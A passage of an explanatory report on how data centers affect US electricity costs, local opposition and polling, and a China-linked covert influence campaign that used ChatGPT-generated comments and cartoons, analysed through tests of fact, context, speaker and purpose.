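But there is more than one reasonable way to measure those costs. Suppose a utility's network costs $100 million a year. Households account for 70 percent of demand in the peak hour, but only 60 percent of the electricity sold over the year, because the utility's data centers run all night. Households owe $70 million if the commission divides the cost by peak demand, and $60 million if it divides it by electricity sold. Each group of customers argues for the method under which it owes less.

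*Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) is the best-known account of how these choices can favor data centers. Martin and Peskoe, lawyers at Harvard, where Peskoe directs the Electricity Law Initiative, reviewed nearly 50 state proceedings on data centers' rates. They point out that utilities start with an advantage because they propose the rates and hold the records needed to check them. Utilities also profit from what they build, so they gain from attracting a customer that needs new lines and power plants, even if other customers pay for some of the construction.

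### Who pays for a new power line

Transmission lines are the clearest example of shared costs. In December 2023, PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects. It said it needed them because power plants were closing and because of "unprecedented data center load growth", mainly in Virginia. PJM divided half of the cost among utilities by their share of regional demand and the other half by how much a computer model estimated each utility would benefit.

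According to Martin and Peskoe, Maryland utilities' share of the bill was about 10 percent, or $500 million. The state's investor-owned utilities charge households an average of 66 percent of their transmission costs, which would make the households' share about $330 million. Utilities recover such sums over decades, with interest and profit. If the first year's charge is 12 percent of the construction cost, and two million households split their share of it, each would pay about $20 that year, or $1.65 a month.

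Some of that $1.65 would be fair under almost any rule. Power plant closures created part of the need for new lines, and new lines can make everyone's supply more reliable. But Maryland's regulators could not have charged the rest to the data centers in Virginia, because they can divide Maryland's share only among Maryland customers. Lapp's office has asked federal regulators to step in. It says Maryland customers are paying hundreds of millions of dollars for projects driven by data centers in northern Virginia.

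Customers can also share the cost of a line that serves only one data center. In July 2024, Virginia's largest utility, Dominion, applied to build a $23 million project for a new data center. The state commission's staff found that without the data center, the project "likely, if not certainly, would not be needed at this time." Under the utility's existing rates, households would pay about half of the cost.

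The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, looked for more such projects in *Connection Costs* (2025). It found that utilities in seven PJM states passed on more than $4 billion in data center connection costs to their customers in 2024. Those customers include data centers, so households' share is smaller. The total is still strong evidence that the practice was common, because it comes from adding up individual projects.

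Data centers can also reduce their share of these costs by drawing less power from the grid during peak demand. Many utilities charge large customers for transmission according to their demand in the peak hour of the year. If a network costs $100 million a year and a data center accounts for 100 MW of its 1,000 MW peak, the data center owes $10 million. But if it predicts the peak hour and runs on its own generators during that hour, it owes nothing, and the other customers pay the full $100 million. Switching to generators helps a grid that is short of power, but the data center still uses the lines for the rest of the year.

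### Discounts, tax breaks and unused equipment

Some large customers negotiate their own contracts with a utility. If the price is below the cost of serving them, the utility can try to recover the difference from its other customers the next time it changes its rates. Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on such contracts with data centers. They found that regulators often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis, and routinely let utilities keep the terms secret. Few outsiders objected, since fighting a contract is expensive and its effect on any one household is small. Mississippi has removed its regulators' power to review utilities' contracts with data centers.

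Their strongest evidence of deliberate cost-shifting is a lawsuit against Duke Energy that did not involve a data center. Internal documents showed that Duke had offered a large customer a $325 million discount and planned to "shift the cost of the discount" to its other customers. The documents became public only because a competitor sued. The case shows that a utility had the motive and the means to shift costs this way, but not that any particular data center received such a discount.

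Martin and Peskoe do not estimate how much households have lost through secret contracts, and the secrecy makes that hard to estimate. They write that they are "skeptical" of utilities' assurances, and they accept that a data center could in theory pay too much, although they think it unlikely. Peskoe was blunter in Floodlight's *Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers*, saying, "We're all paying for the energy costs of the world's wealthiest corporations." His claim is fair for some shared transmission costs, but nobody has shown that it is true of the contracts in general.

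Many states also exempt data centers from sales tax on servers and other equipment. Virginia gave up $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year through its exemption, according to the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission. Taxpayers bear the cost, which does not appear on electricity bills. Unlike a capacity payment, the exemption directly benefits the companies that own the computers. The local property taxes that data centers pay offset some of the cost and make up a large part of the budget in places such as Loudoun County.

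A data center that never opens can cost other customers more than one that does, because a utility may build a line for it and then have no large customer to help pay. The cost can also spread to neighboring utilities. When American Electric Power (AEP) planned new lines for data centers in Ohio, other utilities pointed out that PJM divides half the cost of a regional line among utilities by their share of demand. If the data centers failed to arrive, AEP's share would not grow, and customers elsewhere would pay more for unneeded lines.

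### What Virginia's auditors and the companies say

In *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), consultants for the state's audit commission found that existing rates divided costs appropriately and that data centers were paying the full cost of their service. But they expected growing demand to raise everyone's costs. They estimated that by 2040 a typical Dominion household could pay $14 to $37 more a month for generation and transmission, before inflation.

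The auditors' findings on fair rates and higher bills are compatible. If a utility has to build expensive new plants, it can divide the cost fairly and still charge each household more than before. Defenders of data centers who cite the fair rates and critics who cite the higher bills can therefore both be right.

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, says its members are committed to paying their full cost of service. A study that Amazon commissioned from E3, the consultancy that had also worked for Virginia's auditors, found that the Amazon data centers it examined brought utilities more revenue than they cost to serve. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to ask for rates high enough to cover the costs of its data centers and said it would not seek local property tax reductions. The earlier research by Watten and colleagues also supports the industry's case, because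 it found that households paid slightly less where businesses bought more electricity.

The Amazon study is less independent than the Virginia one because Amazon paid for it. A data center could also more than cover its local utility's costs and still raise the price of capacity across the PJM region.

### Large-load tariffs

A large-load tariff sets electricity rates and contract terms for very large customers, such as data centers. It usually requires a customer to sign a long contract and pay for most of the power it reserved, even if it uses less. The customer may also have to provide collateral, such as cash or a bank guarantee, because a data center may belong to a subsidiary with too few other assets to cover the minimum payment if it runs out of money.

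AEP's Ohio utility stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in 2023 while it worked out how to serve them. It first proposed that data centers pay for 90 percent of their maximum demand for ten years. Technology companies objected that the terms singled out data centers from other large customers. Ohio's utility commission approved a somewhat different version in July 2025, and Virginia's commission approved one for Dominion that November.

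| | AEP Ohio | Dominion in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | New data centers above 25 MW | Large users of 25 MW or more |
| Length of contract | Up to 12 years, including 4 to build up demand | 14 years |
| Minimum payment for lines | 85 percent of reserved demand | 85 percent of reserved demand |
| Minimum payment for power plants | None | 60 percent of reserved demand |
| Start | 2025 | January 2027 |

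A data center in Ohio that reserves 100 MW but uses only 40 MW would pay for the lines to deliver 85 MW. In Virginia, a data center that reserves 100 MW and uses nothing would pay for the lines to deliver 85 MW and for 60 MW of generation. Dominion would have to find other buyers for the remaining 40 MW of generation or ask its other customers to cover the cost.

These terms also discourage speculation. AEP Ohio had inquiries for about 30,000 MW of data centers before its tariff and requests for about 13,000 MW afterward. Many of the projects that dropped out may never have been serious, since a developer with no tenant has little reason to promise twelve years of payments.

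Neither tariff stops data centers from raising the capacity price. AEP Ohio's minimum payment covers only lines, because its customers buy their generation from other suppliers. Dominion's tariff does cover generation, but a contract signed in Virginia doesn't protect households in New Jersey or Maryland. Large-load tariffs therefore work much better against the risk of unused equipment than against the price increase that the campaign's comments were about.

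### The companies' pledge and the federal rules

In March 2026, technology companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) says the pledge is meant to make large users pay for the generation and infrastructure needed to serve them. The department wants to let these customers "build, bring, or buy" the capacity they need.

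Data centers would not make capacity scarcer if each one brought enough new supply when it opened. But the pledge is voluntary, and regulators still decide what each customer pays. New supply may also arrive too late, since a power plant that opens in 2031 won't lower prices in 2028. The PJM auction held four months after the pledge attracted very little new capacity. In June, PJM began helping data center companies find power suppliers for contracts that often run for ten years or more, which could eventually make the pledge more concrete.

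Federal regulators can do only part of what critics want, because states set retail rates. In June 2026, FERC ordered six grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. It chose this over the national rule that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had suggested, according to Latitude Media. The order does not cover the main Texas grid. The law firm White & Case notes that FERC declined to claim any new authority over how large customers connect, but said it was guarding against an unfair division of wholesale costs.

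FERC asked the operators to address five issues, including how to prevent cost shifts and make transmission costs more transparent, as Howland (2026) reported in August. Howland (2026) had reported in July, in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, that consumer advocates from five states complained that the order to PJM did not address who pays for upgrades to the wider network, which are the costs in the Maryland example.

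The operators replied in November. PJM proposed its combined study of large loads and power plants, while others focused on flexible demand, cost transparency or requirements for customers to bring their own capacity, according to Howland. Better studies can show what a data center will need, but they don't require it to cover the cost. Senator Adam Schiff has proposed the *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026*, which would require FERC to issue a final rule on connecting large loads.

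### PJM's backstop purchase

PJM also plans a one-time purchase of new capacity, called the Reliability Backstop Procurement, to fill the gap left by its auctions. The Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states called for emergency action in January 2026. The version PJM filed in July offered contracts of up to 15 years at a maximum average price of $555/MW-day, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM originally aimed to buy about 6,800 MW, which would have cost nearly $1.4 billion a year at the maximum price, before any offsetting revenue.

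A contract of that length might persuade someone to build a power plant, which a one-year capacity price often fails to do. It also commits customers to paying for 15 years, even if the data centers that justified the purchase leave after five. The argument over the backstop has therefore been mostly about who would have to pay.

PJM planned to charge utilities and other suppliers and let each state decide how to divide the costs. If a state gave no instructions, PJM would divide them by peak demand, adjusted for the large loads in its forecast, according to a July letter from its board (PJM (2026)). A supplier charged because of a data center could still pass the cost on to its other customers. The board warned that, without state rules, "it is unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned", as Utility Dive reported.

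On 29 September, the day before PJM was due to start taking offers, FERC approved only part of the plan. Its main concern was cost allocation, according to *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026). FERC suspended the purchase for five months, and in October the Department of Energy backed FERC's call for changes.

PJM filed a new version of its reliability backstop proposal on 29 October. It changed how PJM would divide the costs, how much credit suppliers must have, and what they owe if they leave. PJM now says the large loads causing the shortage should pay for the purchase, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (2026) reports that bidding would open on 1 March 2027 and that PJM would announce the winners on 10 May. Until the purchase takes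 place and suppliers send out bills, nobody can be sure that households won't pay for it.

The purchase may also be much smaller than planned. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said it could shrink to 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If PJM had bought the full amount in October 2026, customers could have been committed to years of paying for capacity that was no longer needed under the new forecasts.

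PJM's demand curve keeps the price high even when supply is just short of the requirement, so July's capacity price would probably have reached the cap with a 630 MW shortage too. The lower forecasts therefore don't mean that the price was a mistake, but they show how quickly expected demand can change after customers have started paying for it.

### The operators in the cartoons

American officials have made accusations similar to those in the cartoons. Lapp called the December auction part of "a massive transfer of wealth from residential utility customers to large corporations". He said the transfer benefited data centers that did not pay for the increases they caused, owners of existing power plants, and utilities that profited from building more equipment. In July, Maryland governor Wes Moore said his administration "refuses to allow corporations to pad their pockets while Marylanders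 shoulder the cost", according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026).

Lapp's list is more accurate than the cartoons because it includes the companies that receive the money. There is good evidence that households pay more because of data centers, at least in PJM, and that power plant owners gain. Households also clearly pay for some power lines that utilities would not have built without data centers. People still dispute whether data centers as a group pay less than their fair share. The answer varies by state and contract, and it depends on whether a fair share means the same price as everyone else pays or the full increase in costs that a new customer causes.

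The cartoons exaggerate by showing data center operators collecting bags of money from families' electricity bills. Higher capacity prices raise the operators' own costs too, and a company that saves on transmission may still lose money on AI. Sales tax exemptions would have supported the cartoonists' case better. They save the companies hundreds of millions of dollars a year in Virginia alone, but none of the published posts or summaries mentions them.

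## The local opposition the campaign drew on

In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center. Residents complained, among other things, that it would raise utility rates. The port canceled the project a month later, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. The recall came about a year before PJM's first very high capacity price and two and a half years before the campaign's accounts posted about electricity bills on X.

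### Opposition before January 2026

Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes over data centers, is a research project of the AI company 10a Labs (Newton, *What is a data centre and why is everyone freaking out now?*). By March 2025, it had found 142 groups organising against data centers in 24 states, including 42 in Virginia. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* found opposition groups in 42 states by the end of 2025, and its *Q1 2026* found them in 49 by March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of groups rose from 396 to 833 between the end of 2025 and March 2026. The March 2025 count covered only 28 states, so some of the later growth may come from a wider search.

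The campaign came late in this history and did not last long.

| Date | Local opposition | The campaign |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Fairfax County, Virginia, indefinitely defers a data center that neighbors had organised against | None known |
| June 2023 | Cascade Locks recalls two port officials | None known |
| November 2024 | Voters in Warrenton, Virginia, remove every council member who supported an Amazon data center | None known |
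| March 2025 | 142 groups in 24 states | None known |
| Late 2025 | 396 groups in 42 states | Users ask ChatGPT for comments and images |
| January 2026 | Opposition groups continue to multiply | Accounts publish all 90 posts that Linvill later found |
| March 2026 | 833 groups in 49 states | No posts found |

Data Center Watch also adds up the value of projects that companies dropped or postponed amid opposition. Its total was $64 billion for the two years to March 2025, at least $156 billion for all of 2025, and about $130 billion for the first quarter of 2026. These totals can mislead. Only $18 billion of the first $64 billion was for blocked projects, and one proposal in Arizona made up $14 billion of that. The developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 after residents objected to the height of the buildings, the noise and the strain on local resources. Three months later, Tract announced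 a similar project in the same area with the mayor's support.

Data Center Watch warns against attributing every delay to opposition, because permits, power supply and the market also hold projects up. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the research firm Sightline had only nine canceled projects in its database in February 2026, although more than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were late. Opposition was widespread before the campaign, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much construction it prevented.

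The largest delayed project in the first count was the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, inside PJM's region. Two companies wanted to build it on 2,100 acres near the Civil War battlefield at Manassas. Opponents raised concerns about the environment, noise, historic sites and strain on the power grid. A residents' group, the Coalition to Protect Prince William County, formed a statewide coalition with the Sierra Club, the National Parks Conservation Association and others, according to Route Fifty's *Report highlights community pushback stalling $64 billion in data center development nationwide* (2025). Activists filed at least three lawsuits and appealed after a judge dismissed one in October 2024. S&P Global reported that one of the developers, Quality Technology Services, abandoned the project in July 2026.

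### What the polls found

Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026) is based on a survey of 8,512 adults from 20 to 26 January 2026, the month of the posts. In the survey, 38 percent said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs and 6 percent said they were mostly good. A quarter had heard nothing about data centers. Among people who had heard a lot, 67 percent thought they were bad for energy costs and 63 percent thought they were bad for the environment. Most Americans who followed the subject therefore already agreed with the campaign's main argument.

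In two surveys from that March, Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their area, and the University of Pennsylvania found 49 percent opposition. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. Gallup asked whether people would favor or oppose a local data center "to support artificial intelligence" and offered four answers, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", with no neutral option (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). The university asked about new data centers in general and let people say that they neither supported nor opposed them.

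From 16 June to 19 July, the university asked 1,320 adult citizens the same question again. Opposition had risen to 61 percent, and 14 percent were in favor, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. The margin of error was 3.5 points.

The climate news outlet Heatmap has the longest series of polls. In August 2025, 42 percent of voters said they would oppose a data center near their home and 43 percent said they would support one. Opposition reached 51 percent in February 2026, 70 percent in May and about 75 percent in August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The August 2026 poll surveyed 2,045 registered voters. Opposition rose fastest between February and May, after the posts Linvill found had ended.

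Heatmap's May poll of 4,118 registered voters also found that 66 percent of Democrats, 58 percent of independents and 55 percent of Republicans supported halting construction of new data centers nationwide. *The Backlash to the Boom* (Meyer, 2026) reported that 53 percent of respondents in the same poll said data centers had helped drive up electricity prices, compared with 28 percent the previous August.

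YouGov asks whether new data centers are good or bad for the country, not whether people want one nearby. In a survey released in late August, 24 percent said good and 47 percent said bad, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*. That 23-point gap was about the same as at the start of June, when "bad" led "good" by 26 points, according to The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026).

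### Why people object

In April 2026, Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words, and many gave more than one. The figures below come from Gallup, the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) and RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*.

| Reason | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
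| Use of resources of any kind | 50% |
| Water use (part of the 50%) | 18% |
| Energy use (part of the 50%) | 18% |
| Quality of life, including traffic, land and property values | 22% |
| Economic costs, including utility bills | About 20% |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% |
| Negative views of AI | 14% |

About a fifth of opponents mentioned higher utility bills, the general cost of living or public spending on construction, so at most that share mentioned utility bills. Some of the 18 percent who named energy use may also have been thinking of their bills, but others probably meant the grid or pollution from power plants.

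Bills rank higher in surveys that ask people to choose or rate concerns. Global Strategy Group's *Americans hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) reports that 38 percent of respondents put utility costs among their top three concerns, and 27 percent put water supply among theirs. The poll was conducted for America Is All In, which wants wind and solar power for data centers. Fortune (2026) reported that a Milltown Partners survey of 6,872 registered voters found more concern about household finances than about the local environment. Only 8 percent of the people in that survey lived near a data center, while nearly all Americans get an electricity bill.

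It is harder to tell how much of the opposition comes from distrust of AI. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which University of Virginia researchers compared attitudes to data centers, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people judge the other facilities on their own merits but treat a data center as a stand-in for the AI industry. If they are right, distrust of AI influences more opponents than the 14 percent who mentioned it to Gallup.

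The University of Pennsylvania's results suggest otherwise. Sixty percent of heavy AI users opposed local data centers, compared with 64 percent of people who never used AI. Between the two surveys, opposition rose 12 points, while expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Both studies could be right if people distrust AI companies regardless of what they think of the technology. But a stable opinion of AI cannot easily explain such a rapid rise in opposition.

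### Protests, bans and votes

On a coordinated day of action in July 2026, protesters held more than 140 demonstrations in 42 states, according to Newton. By August, more than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centers, according to Heatmap's research service. Some politicians and developers say China pays for the protests, but experts interviewed for WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* were skeptical. The analytics company Graphika, which had followed the subject on several social platforms for a year, found that Americans were leading the conversation online.

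State governments moved more slowly. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a moratorium. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued an order on 14 July suspending state environmental permits for up to a year.

Voters took the restrictive side on 40 of the 41 local data center measures on the ballot on 3 November 2026, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures against data centers, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 measures in favor of data centers, including four that would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Nine of the 41 were non-binding.

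These places are not a fair sample of the country. Citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), and people usually collect signatures where they expect to win. But an October poll found similar opposition across Ohio, which had 21 of the measures. In that poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

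One of the Ohio measures covers several grievances at once, as Grove City now requires voters' approval for any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The measure gives residents control over land and water, but much less over their electricity bills, because PJM's capacity price is regional.

### Texas

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, halted approvals of new data centers in Texas until the state had audited every project seeking to connect to its grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The audit covers water as well as power (Kite and Rowe, 2026, *Texas halts power grid connections for new data centers*). Abbott said a surge in demand could make the electricity supply less reliable. President Trump called the pause a mistake, but Abbott publicly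 defended it.

Abbott said the new rules had stopped about 1,800 projects, according to TNW. He also told regulators to protect residents from the cost of new infrastructure and suggested banning data centers in rural areas. The projects' combined demand was five times what Texas could currently supply, although many would probably never have opened, as with the requests to Dominion in Virginia. The halt may also limit growth less than the number of projects suggests. *Texas' data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support* (Cobler, 2026) reports that the industry supported the audits and that policy watchers doubted they would slow growth much.

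On 28 August, the day after X announced that it had found the bot farm, Fox News asked Abbott whether China was behind the concerns about data centers. He said that China was trying to influence the debate, but that he had acted after listening to Texans and "none of that has anything to do with China."

Other evidence supports Abbott, which matters because a governor is unlikely to admit to having fallen for foreign propaganda. By March 2025, members of both parties in the Texas Senate already wanted tighter rules for data centers. The posts that Linvill found contained links to news about PJM's capacity auction, which doesn't affect bills in Texas.

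### What the posts took up and what they left out

The campaign drew on a real grievance that many people shared. In 2025, resident Lorraine McAvoy told local media that the cost of new infrastructure "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility", according to Fortune. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door he knocked on. The campaign also made a claim about strain on the grid, which researchers at Caltech named as the main concern in local opposition.

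The published posts and summaries do not mention water, noise, farmland, property values or distrust of AI. Concerns about water had helped stop projects in Tucson and Indiana, according to the Caltech researchers. OpenAI wrote that the operation exploited concerns about energy prices "and local impacts of data center development", but none of its examples deals with a local impact. The posts were about a regional auction, and nothing published from them names a project or town.

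The campaign may have covered more topics than the surviving evidence shows. Linvill's search for #capacityauction would naturally find posts about the auction, and X published only a few examples from its 200 accounts. If other accounts in the network complained about noise or water, outsiders would probably not know.

The narrow focus on electricity prices would also have suited people working from China. A post about a rezoning dispute has to get the roads, the officials and the hearing date right, and neighbors will notice mistakes. A post about an auction result needed no such local detail, and the operators could take the result from one newspaper article. The result also concerned far more people than any single building site would have. But these posts gave readers nothing to do, while opponents in Prince William County had a particular project to fight and could go to court.

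Real residents could also give details that would be hard to supply for an invented one. At an event in West Oneonta, New York, in August 2026, Geoff Doyle said his electricity bill had risen from $250.13 in October 2025 to $528.57 in July 2026, and blamed the state's data centers. His bills are weaker evidence of data centers' effect on prices than PJM's auction results, because they compare a mild month with a hot one and New York is outside PJM's region. But Doyle gave his name, town and utility, and his neighbors could ask him about the bill.

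## How accurate claims served a deceptive campaign

The campaign's operators invented the Americans they posed as, so unlike Geoff Doyle, these people had no electricity bills to show. Yet most of what outsiders have seen of the accounts' posts about electricity was accurate or close to it. A message can misrepresent the facts, their context, the speaker or the purpose, and separating these four makes the deception easier to describe.

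### Four tests

False claims are the simplest case. PJM's capacity price for 2027/28 was $333.44/MW-day, so a post giving it as $900 would be false no matter who wrote it.

True facts can still mislead if they lack context. Jennifer Allen, who studies misleading news, gives an example in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 election was a true report about discarded military ballots. Only nine were discarded, seven of them votes for Donald Trump, but the headline did not give the number. Paltering is the strategic use of true statements to create a misleading impression (*JANUS*, 2026). Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence supports, so a message can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

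The other two tests concern the speaker and the purpose of the message, not its subject. A restaurant owner who posts a glowing review under an invented customer's name is lying about the speaker, even if the food is excellent. A real customer who writes the same review in return for a free dinner, without mentioning the dinner, is hiding the purpose.

The usual terms, disinformation and misinformation, describe false or misleading content. People spread disinformation deliberately, while those who spread misinformation may believe it. In 2017, Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan popularised a third term, malinformation, in a report for the Council of Europe. It means genuine information that someone spreads to cause harm, such as a private email or a home address.

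Many people dislike the word malinformation because it groups true statements with lies. An agency fighting malinformation may end up deciding which true things people should not say. The subject is sensitive in the United States, where the Trump administration, DiResta writes, has spent years portraying even the fight against disinformation as a pretext for censorship. The term also depends on intent, so the same sentence could be malinformation from one account and ordinary speech from another.

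"Malinformation" is a poor description of the electricity posts because it focuses on intent to harm. The operators may have wanted to harm the American data center industry, but so do many residents who testify under their own names against a project at a council meeting. OpenAI's term, "covert influence operation," is more useful because it refers to the operators hiding their identities.

### Applying the tests to a post

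Among the screenshots that X published were posts sharing a Southern Maryland Chronicle article about data centers, probably its December report on PJM's auction.

If so, the post does well on facts, since the article's figures match PJM's, but less well on context. The article included several cautions, but its headline put the higher costs in 2026, a year too early, and many people see only the headline. A study of more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 found that users had shared 75 percent of news links without opening them, according to NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*. Habits on X may differ, but most people who saw the link probably didn't read as far as the permitting delays.

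The post looked like someone passing on a local story they had come across, but X judged that the account misrepresented who was behind it.

It very likely fails the purpose test too, although the real purpose is the least certain part of the case. OpenAI thinks such themes attract Chinese operators because they can sow distrust of American companies and institutions "to help Beijing gain a strategic advantage in AI development". According to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, Linvill told NPR that China usually cares much more about what Americans think of China than about what happens in their local communities. He also said Chinese state media seemed more intent on promoting China's own data centers. A contractor might have posted about capacity prices mainly to have something to show a client. Either purpose would have surprised a reader who thought a neighbor had written the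 post.

A post with a cartoon is less accurate, because it shows data center operators collecting money that mostly goes to power plant owners. Readers expect cartoons to exaggerate, but they would find it hard to correct for this error without knowing how a capacity auction works.

### The invented data leak

OpenAI's report also covers posts that fail all four tests. Beginning in late 2025, a set of X accounts posted versions of the same story, that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI calls these allegations "entirely false".

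OpenAI connects the accounts to Tech and Tariffs, the second group it banned. Users in that group asked for cartoons of President Trump with no imagery of China or its leader, Xi Jinping. One user called their own accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments.

The evidence linking the accounts that posted about stolen data to the Tech and Tariffs accounts is their behavior. None of the posts about stolen data appeared to contain text from OpenAI's models, but the accounts that published them repeatedly interacted with the Tech and Tariffs accounts. They also reposted a message that a Tech and Tariffs user had written with ChatGPT, alleging that American intelligence agencies hacked mobile networks. Accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. Every account that quoted it looked inauthentic,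 dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI concludes only that the two sets were "likely" part of one network, which seems about right for this evidence.

OpenAI was judging an accusation against itself, so its word alone does not settle whether the leak happened. But the accounts that complained also suggest there was no leak. A real one would probably have drawn complaints from established users with varied stories, but these came from new accounts with almost no followers.

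| Test | Link to local news | Cartoon of operators getting rich | Story of stolen ChatGPT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Accurate figures, but a headline with the wrong year | Exaggerated | False, according to OpenAI |
| Context | Cautions appear only in the article | Omits the power plant owners who receive most of the money | Presents an invented event as real |
| Speaker | Disguised | Disguised | Disguised |
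| Purpose | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

The disguise played a different role in these posts. Readers can check PJM's price against PJM's announcement, so they do not need to trust whoever posts it. But when someone says that a data leak damaged their life, readers have to rely on that person's word, and if the person does not exist, the story has no basis.

### What the press and the platforms called it

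Neither OpenAI nor X said whether the campaign's electricity claims were true. OpenAI described an attempt to "manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI", and X used nearly the same words eleven weeks later. X said the accounts had broken its authenticity policy but, as TNW pointed out, did not call any of the claims false. OpenAI didn't call the electricity claims false either, which is more telling because it was so blunt about the data leak in the same report. Both companies wrote that the accounts had "claimed" things about electricity prices, which let them avoid a verdict on a question that affects their own industry.

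Many of the news stories and databases that covered the campaign blurred the distinction between its deceptive methods and its accurate claims. The headline of The News International's *Openai bans China-linked accounts over fake electricity bill outrage* (2026) makes the outrage sound fake, but the article reports that PJM's market monitor had connected higher prices to data centers, and that three US senators had asked Amazon, Google and Meta about the effect on households.

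SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* repeatedly calls the posts disinformation, while also explaining that the cartoons drew on genuine reporting. Its headline is also wrong, since OpenAI had found no sign that the accounts made anyone hate data centers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive* refers to a "disinformation campaign" by "hackers", although OpenAI had not accused this group of hacking. It concludes more carefully that exploiting a concern does not make it illegitimate. Engadget's *OpenAI says fake accounts from China tried to turn Americans* correctly applies the word "fake" to the accounts rather than to their claims.

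The databases that researchers use to count AI incidents disagree as well. OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* says the accounts spread misinformation. An AI system wrote that summary, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns that it is not an official view. In February, the OECD's incident monitor also used "misinformation" in *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns* (2026), about an operation that included false death notices and the impersonation of American officials. The monitor therefore uses the same word for forged death notices and links to PJM's auction results.

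AI Incident Database's *Incident 1580* (2026) uses OpenAI's term, "covert influence operations". It lists a similar incident in which the propaganda group Storm-1516 reportedly spread fabricated stories about a data center in Armenia. Both cases concern data centers, but the Armenian stories would fail a fact-check.

TechSpot went furthest in defending the campaign's claims. It objected to OpenAI's statement that the accounts had "claimed" electricity prices were rising, and replied, "But it really is happening". TechSpot was right that many households were paying more because of data centers. But as evidence of rising prices, it cited Bloomberg's 267 percent figure without saying that this was an increase in wholesale prices. It repeated the figure in August in *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026).

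### Why an operator would use true material

A true claim is useful to an operator partly because people who check it will find that it is accurate, and a link to a real newspaper may reassure even people who never click it.

True claims also give fact-checkers little to correct, and adding context takes longer than correcting a false number. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites research which found that people judge selective use of facts much less harshly than false information, even though it can mislead them just as badly. An operator who leaves out the shortage of new power plants therefore risks less credibility than one who invents a price.

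The third advantage is that the material matched what many readers already believed, as Pew's January survey showed. Such messages meet little resistance but also change few minds. They are therefore an odd way to shift public opinion, though a reasonable way to make an account look normal.

X's rule against inauthentic accounts applies whether or not their posts are true, so accuracy did not protect the accounts. The operators may never have thought about any of this. A news report about an auction was easy to find and turn into a cartoon, and OpenAI has published no evidence that the operators considered making something up instead.

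### Research on accurate but misleading stories

The best evidence that true stories can mislead on a large scale comes from *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024). They examined whether false stories or merely slanted ones had done more to discourage Americans from getting COVID-19 vaccines.

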